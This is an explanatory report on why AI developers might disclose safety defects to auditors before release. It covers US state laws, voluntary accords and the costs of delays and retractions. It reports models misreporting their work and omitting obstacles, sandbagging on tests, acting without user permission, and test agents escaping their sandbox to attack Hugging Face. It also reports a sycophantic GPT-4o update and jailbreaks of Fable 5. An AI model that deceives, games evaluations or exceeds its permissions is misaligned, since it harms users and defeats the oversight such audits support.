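# Incentives to disclose AI safety defects to auditors before release when no law requires it

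## What disclosure to an auditor before release involves, and what the law leaves voluntary

The companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous behaviour before release. These tests sometimes reveal a safety defect, which is a property of the model or its safeguards that makes harm likely enough to bear on the decision to release. For example, the model may report finishing work it never did, or a filter meant to stop it from helping with a cyberattack may fail when a user rephrases the request. The developer can repair the defect, delay or cancel the release, or go ahead regardless. It can also tell an auditor, a person or body outside the company that examines its models or safety practices and reaches its own conclusions. Pre-release disclosure means telling an auditor about the defect before customers can use the model.

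Few laws require a developer to disclose safety defects to an auditor before release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models since 2025, but these mainly cover what developers must publish and which accidents they must report. Disclosure to auditors therefore depends largely on the developer's own interest. One obvious reason to disclose is to avoid a retraction, the withdrawal of a model that customers already use.

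### From training to release

Training a new model can take weeks or months. Engineers fit the model to a vast body of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, saving intermediate versions (checkpoints) as they go. Company staff test these checkpoints by measuring what the model can do in areas such as biology and hacking, and by trying to provoke bad behaviour and get past the safeguards.

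Some developers then give outside testers access to their models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this worked for GPT-5. Outside teams got secure access to early checkpoints and some of OpenAI's own test results. Those working on cybersecurity and biological risk tested the model with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. Managers use results like these to decide whether to release the model and on what terms. The release usually comes with a system card, a document that summarises the tests.

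The developer makes four separate decisions in this sequence, which discussions of "transparency" tend to conflate. It decides whether to look for a defect at all, including which tests to run, how intensively and for how many weeks. It decides whether to tell an auditor what it has found or suspects. It also decides whether to act, by retraining the model, strengthening a filter or holding back the release, and whether to tell the public.

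Finding a defect, fixing it, telling an auditor and telling the public are separate steps, and a developer can take some without the others. It can find and fix a defect without telling anyone, and customers may be no worse off. It can tell an auditor and release the model without fixing the defect. It can also publish a defect in the system card without telling an auditor first. An auditor may know about a defect that the public never learns of, because the contract often lets the developer approve what the auditor publishes. A developer that never looked for defects has none to disclose, which is hard to detect from outside because a lack of recorded defects looks the same whether the tests found nothing or nobody ran them.

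### Who the auditors are, and what they examine

METR, a nonprofit in California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests for scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it conceals from its developer. Both have published reports on OpenAI models after OpenAI reviewed the drafts. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for inspecting how models behave. Goodfire, a company, specialises in interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal computations.

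Governments run auditors too. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the British government's technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the US Department of Commerce. OpenAI works with both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how CAISI researchers tested two successive sets of safeguards on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that in May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release.

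Most of this work is model testing, which is narrower than an audit. A capability test measures whether a model can do tasks such as planning a laboratory procedure or breaking into a network. An audit of safety practices covers the whole company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to look beyond individual models because risk also comes from computing hardware and company governance, and because a model can do harm inside the company without ever reaching a customer. Such an auditor would read governance records and interview staff.

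An intermediate form of disclosure lets outside assessors review a developer's experiments without repeating them. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI ran experiments to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside assessors reviewed the method and recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and gave reasons for declining others.

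How much an auditor depends on disclosure varies with the kind of audit. An auditor with a checkpoint and a few weeks will find a defect only if their own tests happen to expose it, whereas one who can read the developer's internal test records would find it there. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they could rule out material deception by it. In January 2026 they judged that the best current audits reached only the lowest level and that the top two levels were not yet feasible. If that is right, auditors have learned of a developer's own findings mostly when the developer chose to mention them.

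### The legal position in December 2026

Of the three American state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three apply to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they impose heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

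| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Published risk summary with each release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the incident report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
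| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Duty to tell an auditor of a defect before release | None | None | None |

The heaviest duties concern publication. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to several subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. Similarly, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, developers must explain whether and how they manage these risks, but the bill sets no standard for the answer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires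 more detail in the framework but contains the same line about outside evaluators.

So the law already governs the decision to tell the public, at least for the gravest dangers. All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that feeds one user's delusions and a coding agent that conceals its failures from customers both fall well short of this threshold.

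Incident reporting comes too late to catch most defects found in development, because three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require that harm has already happened. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, which an auditor would want to know about. But this conduct counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that finds such deception in a test designed to elicit it therefore has no incident to report, while one that finds the same conduct in ordinary internal use may have to report it within 15 days. The exemption means developers need not fear that a well-designed test will trigger a report, but it also lets them decide whether to disclose what the test finds.

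The law does require some disclosure that can come before a model's release. Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves. New York and Illinois have similar rules. A summary could reveal a defect in an unreleased model, but it would go to a state agency that has no role in the release decision.

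If a company doesn't disclose a defect to an auditor, its employees have little scope to do so themselves. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Illinois also protects reports to its emergency agency. Neither state includes outside auditors among the recipients it lists.

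California came close to requiring audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, called third-party evaluation a key instrument of transparency and suggested safe harbours (legal protection) for evaluators. A version of SB 53 then required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another California Assembly analysis. The enacted law does not require them. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that without outside verification the state could enforce the law only in egregious cases.

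From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to retain an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

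This is the strongest American rule, but it does not require disclosure before release. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially done what the Act's section on frameworks and publication requires, and how good its internal controls are. Audits are annual and not tied to model launches, so a model could go on sale in February and first be audited in November. An auditor who asks for test records may well find a defect in them, but the Act does not require the developer to tell the auditor about defects it finds. A developer that had promised to do so in its own framework would be an exception, since Illinois and New York can both penalise a large developer for breaking its framework.

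The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws for that reason. The Act's accompanying Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further on outside evaluation. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions such as when they can find no suitable evaluator, and to report on those risks to the EU's AI Office around the time of release. This is closer to pre-release disclosure than anything in the American statutes, but it binds only the companies that sign.

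### What developers have agreed to do voluntarily

The US federal government has chosen agreements over mandates. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Donald Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

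The order deals with access to a model and covers only cyber capabilities. It does not commit a developer to hand over its own findings along with the model. The framework might, but outsiders cannot check. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that officials had finished the framework on time and would not disclose its contents. On September 9, a coalition letter from ARI (2026) urged the president to publish it.

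The second arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers more ground. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026, using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, though by December the White House was naming SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control. First, they will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, an internal team will check that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by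 Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Fourth, an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold the first board review by January 31.

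Trump called the Accord morally binding, and it has no other force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a model before its auditor had reached a view. The quoted commitments are about controls. An auditor checking whether a company's detection works will naturally ask what it has detected, so some disclosure should follow, but the company has not promised to report a defect without being asked.

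Anthropic has made such a promise to the government. It will notify the appropriate officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and will share the new safeguards it builds in response for independent testing. It has also pledged early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic itself decides which jailbreaks are significant, and the pledge covers misuse by users more clearly than faults in the model's own behavior.

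### The hypothesis

The law and the voluntary agreements both leave developers free not to tell auditors about defects before release. The economic argument for expecting them to do so anyway is that a retraction costs a developer more than finding the same defect early.

That reasoning holds only if the late cost, which the developer pays if the defect comes to light after release, exceeds the early cost of testing, repair and delay. It also depends on developers giving the late cost its proper weight when a launch date is close and discovery is uncertain. Even then, the saving comes from finding and fixing the defect, which a developer can do alone. Telling an auditor benefits the developer only if it adds something more, perhaps because the auditor finds what the staff missed or because customers and courts treat the developer better for having told. If developers search hard, repair what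 they find and tell no one, the hypothesis will be wrong even if retraction is as expensive as assumed.

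## What a defect costs when it is found during development

The cost of dealing with defects during development has four parts. The developer has to search for defects, repair the ones it finds and hold the model back in the meantime, and it may have to cancel the release if the repair fails. Only the search costs money whether or not there are defects to find. A developer that cuts the search also postpones the other three costs, because they arise only after a defect is found.

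Companies rarely publish what defects found during development cost them. The public evidence is mainly a few delays at OpenAI, one model it cancelled in September 2026, and the revenue figures Anthropic disclosed for its stock market listing.

### Searching

Staff do most of the work of finding defects. They decide what might go wrong, design tests and read records of how the model behaved. OpenAI described part of this routine for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released on September 3, 2026. Its staff reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer worked, then used their newest automated attackers to look for new ones. They also ran a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Further training can change a model's behaviour, so staff have to repeat much of this work on later checkpoints.

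The computing for a single test can cost far less than the staff who build it. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which a model tries to obtain an administrator's encrypted password. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at an average of about $168 each, UNIAN reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* (2026), citing The Guardian. The 12 attempts therefore cost about $2,000. That is the cost of one test in one subject, and a developer runs many. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had also passed every attempt, so the institute will need a harder test to tell the next models apart, which will take specialists more months to build.

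Searching for defects also gets harder as models learn to recognise tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), suspected the model of deliberately underperforming on some of the biology tests. If he is right, a developer can learn less from testing even after spending more on it.

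A developer that uses outside testers also has to give them secure access, answer their questions and wait for their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK institute and Apollo Research. For GPT-6.2, according to thezvi, OpenAI used the UK institute again along with Irregular, SecureBio and Sequitur Research, which tested for cyber or biological dangers. A developer can cut back on outside testing without breaking the law. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors OpenAI's promises to state attorneys general, compared two of the company's safety documents. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations. In the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".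 OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 over this weaker document, not the Preparedness Framework.

In 2026 the search for defects itself caused damage. Over one weekend that summer, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Not For Private Gain put the number of agents involved at around 700. Hugging Face bore much of the harm, so this was partly an external cost of OpenAI's testing. OpenAI then added isolated test environments, tighter network restrictions and more monitoring, which make later tests more expensive.

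### Repair

A developer can repair a defect by changing the model or by surrounding it with safeguards. Engineers usually change the model by repeating post-training, the later stage of training, which leaves the base model unchanged. The base model comes from the first and largest stage and can support several releases. Fixing a defect in the base model costs much more. Anthropic warned investors in its revised prospectus that a training run can take weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail, according to Financial Express.

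Safeguards are added outside the model or on top of its training. OpenAI described a layered defence against cyber abuse, in which it trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers (programs that look for dangerous content) across the system, and searches for abuse after the fact. A developer can strengthen a classifier without retraining the model, but the classifier uses computing power for as long as the model is on sale and will block some legitimate customers.

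A filter can catch a request for a working cyberattack, but it is much less useful against a model that misreports its own work, because a false report reads like a true one until someone checks it against a log of what the model did. Developers mostly have to remove that kind of defect through training, which OpenAI had failed to do by late September 2026.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that OpenAI cancelled

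OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 to handle more complex tasks with less human help. On September 28, the day before its developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* (2026), drawing partly on The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had shown more deception in internal tests than its predecessor and in some cases had not accurately disclosed what it had done.

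The other problem was scope. The model could keep pursuing a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026). Yet it had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, which is stopping before the job is finished. These results may well be connected, because a model trained to push through obstacles learns to get past them, and a missing permission is an obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this sort of trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

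Cancelling the release cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because it kept most of what it had built. It said it would look for the cause of the regression and keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. It also had another model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched at the conference the next day. This smaller model came close to GPT-6 Astra on many benchmarks at a fifth of the cost, according to Schenck (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*. The replacement for the cancelled model, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on November 17, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Assuming the cancelled model would have launched in October, customers got their upgrade 17 to 47 days late.

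OpenAI had also suspended training of its most powerful models that same weekend, but that was a separate decision. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the suspension followed an incident in which a different model exploited a flaw in network settings to reach an external chatbot during a test. The suspension was therefore a cost of testing safely.

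The replacement had not fully solved the problem. In the system card for GPT-6.2, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This was similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 anyway and published the result. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily address the underlying issue.

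The public record does not show whether OpenAI told any outside assessor about the defects before it made its decision. The reports all attribute the findings to internal testing, and none names an outside body that saw the model or the results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral". The UK institute had found that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out simulated supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs. Some coverage could leave readers with the impression that the institute was also involved in the GPT-6.1 case. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (2026), for example, set the cancellation beside the institute's finding.

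Despite the silence, OpenAI may have told someone. The UK institute and Apollo Research had both tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and either might have seen an early version of its successor under a confidentiality agreement. A model that is never released usually has no system card to record such testing. Cancellation is the most expensive response to a defect, and it also tends to leave outsiders with the least information about who knew of it.

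### Delay

Cancellations are rare, and delays seem to be fairly common. The best evidence is Zico Kolter's testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release and belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. He testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that models had also been delayed on many other occasions because the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, and he reported no pushback.

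Not For Private Gain, which published the testimony in its September report, noted that outsiders do not know when or why the committee made the two requests. Neither request can have concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, because the report appeared before OpenAI cancelled Astra. The testimony shows that OpenAI can delay a launch for safety reasons, but not how long the delays lasted or whether the committee was responding to a defect or only to incomplete paperwork. The committee is also a poor substitute for an auditor, since every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

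The delay of GPT-6 Astra is better documented. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, so it would expand safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It restarted its largest paused training run on August 28 and released the model six days later. The delay held up research on other models as well as the launch.

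OpenAI also reduced the cost by releasing in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with ordinary subscribers to follow within days, and only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cyber capabilities. A staged release lets a developer start earning before it has settled every safety question, so it rarely has to choose between launching to everyone and launching to no one.

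Anthropic's delay of November 2026 was different because the model did not exist yet, so it had no defect to find or disclose. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. The delay may help Anthropic find and prevent defects later, but it is little evidence of how the company would behave if it had a finished model with a known fault and a launch date.

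### The price of a day

When a release is delayed, the developer loses only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in, because customers keep paying for the models they already use. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, or about $127 million and then $184 million a day. A one-day delay would cost a full day's revenue only if the company had nothing else to sell.

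A one-day delay in releasing a model would cost Anthropic at most about $57 million over a quarter's growth, less than a third of a day's sales in the third quarter. This upper bound assumes that new models account for all of the company's growth and that the delay pushes the whole growth curve back by one day. Anthropic would then earn on each day what it would otherwise have earned the day before, so its total loss over any period would equal daily revenue at the end minus daily revenue at the start. Average daily revenue rose by about $57 million between the second quarter and the third.

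A company growing like Anthropic that lost the 17 to 47 days that OpenAI's customers waited would give up at most about $1 billion to $2.7 billion in revenue over a quarter. The true figure is probably well below that, because some of Anthropic's growth came from new customers for existing models and from new computing capacity, neither of which depends on the launch date. The loss would be larger if the growth continued for longer, and smaller if the company caught up after the launch. OpenAI's own loss could be quite different, since the calculation uses Anthropic's accounts.

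Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, though perhaps not by much in this industry. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It must pay much of that whether or not a model launches on time. If the idle chips have no other use, nearly all the lost revenue is lost profit. But computing power is scarce, and a company can use chips set aside for a delayed model to serve existing customers or run experiments.

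### How rivals raise it

The $57 million ceiling holds only if customers wait. If a competitor launches a better model in the meantime, some will leave, and the developer will lose revenue it already had. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the average one would be worth roughly $9 million a day at the third quarter's rate. If a two-week delay drove such a customer to a rival for a year, the company would lose over $3 billion, several times what it would lose from the two weeks alone.

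It is unclear how often customers switch suppliers. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson, but such promises are easy to make. Business customers have built software and habits around one supplier, though many already use more than one. Jackson expected Anthropic to take advantage of any delay, and thought Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had even stronger incentives to press ahead because they trail the leaders.

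Some evidence suggests that rivals do not slow down together. OpenAI said on August 18 that it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made losing a quarter more awkward than usual. In September, Altman and Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. Whatever their other reasons, a delay costs a company far less when its rivals delay too.

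Some developers' safety rules allow for this pressure. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small, and it promised in that case to press the US government for regulation.

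There is a decent argument for clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards after a rival releases a similar capability. If a dangerous capability is already on the market, one careful company that stays out protects few people and gives up its influence. But these clauses cut the cost of repair when delay is most expensive. A developer that finds a weak safeguard a week after a rival's launch can ask whether it still has to fix it. An auditor who learned of the defect could test whether the clause's conditions were met, which gives the developer another reason not to disclose it.

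The clauses concern safeguards against severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet a looser standard, and no account of the decision gives a numerical threshold for it. OpenAI could presumably lower a standard like that without invoking any clause.

### The old rule that late fixes cost 100 times more

Software engineers have long believed that finding defects early saves more than it costs. The classic source is Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which plots the relative cost of correcting an error against the project phase in which engineers found it. In large projects, an error in the requirements cost up to 100 times as much to correct once the software was in use as it did at the start, because programmers had to redo the designs, code, tests and manuals they had built on it. Boehm found a much flatter curve for small projects.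 *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), which he wrote with Victor Basili, put the ratio for small, noncritical systems nearer to 5 to 1.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017) tested the rule on newer data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The teams had logged the time they spent resolving defects and the phases in which defects arose and disappeared. If the rule held generally, defects that survived more phases should have taken more hours to resolve, but Menzies and colleagues found no consistent or substantial increase. They suggested that the effect might be a historical relic that now appears only in certain kinds of project. The study measured engineers' effort, which Boehm's curve also described, but not the cost of lost customers or lawsuits.

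Trained models differ from both sets of projects, but part of Boehm's reasoning still applies. Later work builds on a base model much as it did on a requirements document. Engineers who find harmful data during pretraining can stop and remove it, but if they find it months later, they have to retrain at great expense or try to cover the fault in post-training. Defects of this kind should be much cheaper to fix when found early.

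When a developer runs a model on its own servers, repairing a defect takes about as much engineering work the day after launch as the day before, because the base model, training methods and filters are the same. The company can also install a new safeguard for every customer at once, as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5 after suspending it. Open-weight models are the exception, because the developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

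Finding defects may even cost less after release, because millions of paying users will try requests that no test team thought of. A developer that counted only its engineers' hours could reasonably decide to release first and fix what customers complain about.

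## What a retraction costs after release

Once customers have a model, engineers' time is often the smallest part of what the developer loses to a defect. Customers can leave, investors can lose confidence and a government can step in. The damage depends partly on whether the developer can still withdraw the model.

### Getting a model back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers controls every copy of it, so it can retract the model by redirecting customers' requests to another version. This takes hours, or at most a day or two, and affects every customer, including those who never read the announcement.

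The mildest retraction is a rollback, a return to an earlier version. A suspension takes the model off sale until the developer or a government agrees that it can return, and a withdrawal ends its sale permanently. The developer can also leave the model running and tighten a filter or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar range of terms for unsafe health products, including "recall", "correction" and "market withdrawal". Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), who study product recalls, note that these terms seem to describe similar events, and that software-operated products make it harder to say what a manufacturer owes its customers.

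A developer cannot retract an open-weight model after release. It can delete the download page, but people keep their copies of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can pass them on.

Recalling a car or a drug is far harder than withdrawing a hosted model, but easier than withdrawing downloaded weights. A carmaker has to contact owners and repair each vehicle at its own expense, and some owners never bring the car in. A drug company has to find and destroy stock spread across pharmacies and homes. But cars wear out and medicines expire, while a downloaded copy of a model will work just as well in ten years.

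Being able to withdraw a product easily strengthens the case for releasing first and fixing later, but it also makes it easier for a government to order a withdrawal. A government can order an AI company to withdraw a product worldwide in one evening, whereas no carmaker could recall its cars that quickly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is about as easy as a retraction gets. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and started restoring the previous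 version on Monday, April 28. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid breaking anything else.

The update got generally good results on OpenAI's standard question sets, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety checks were mostly for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the actual problem, sycophancy in GPT-4o, for some time, but the release process included no test for it.

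OpenAI asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, and some of them noticed something the tests had missed. They said this model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Managers had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and they launched the model.

Part of the cause was a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding the model for approval probably made it more agreeable. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test had a similar weakness because it also relied on what users liked.

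The testers' unease was a suspected defect that OpenAI could have taken to an auditor. Its account mentions no outside testers for this update, and its practice was to use external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for frontier models and risky new products. An auditor who saw the same numbers might also have approved the launch, but a specialist in emotional reliance on chatbots might have recognised what the testers were struggling to describe.

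OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was someone's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, invite some users to try certain models early, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. These measures add work before every later update, and none of them involves telling an auditor.

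OpenAI's own losses were modest. It gave up the update's improvements, spent several days on the repair and had to explain itself in public. If it had held the update back, it would have lost the same improvements but avoided the embarrassment, so it would have lost less, though neither loss was large for a company of its size. Users who took bad advice from the model over those few days were also harmed, but OpenAI did not bear that loss.

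### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after far more outside scrutiny. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

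At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone late that day (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Law 2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control laws because it applied rules about transferring sensitive technology to the use of a model.

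The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. They had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, citing The Wall Street Journal, said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had discussed the security risk with senior officials shortly before the order. By these accounts, the government learned of the problem from Amazon rather than from Anthropic.

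Anthropic agreed that the technique worked but disputed that it mattered. It later found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It said it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, the Amazon technique had unblocked only harmless requests within that margin. The company argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, they would essentially halt all new releases.

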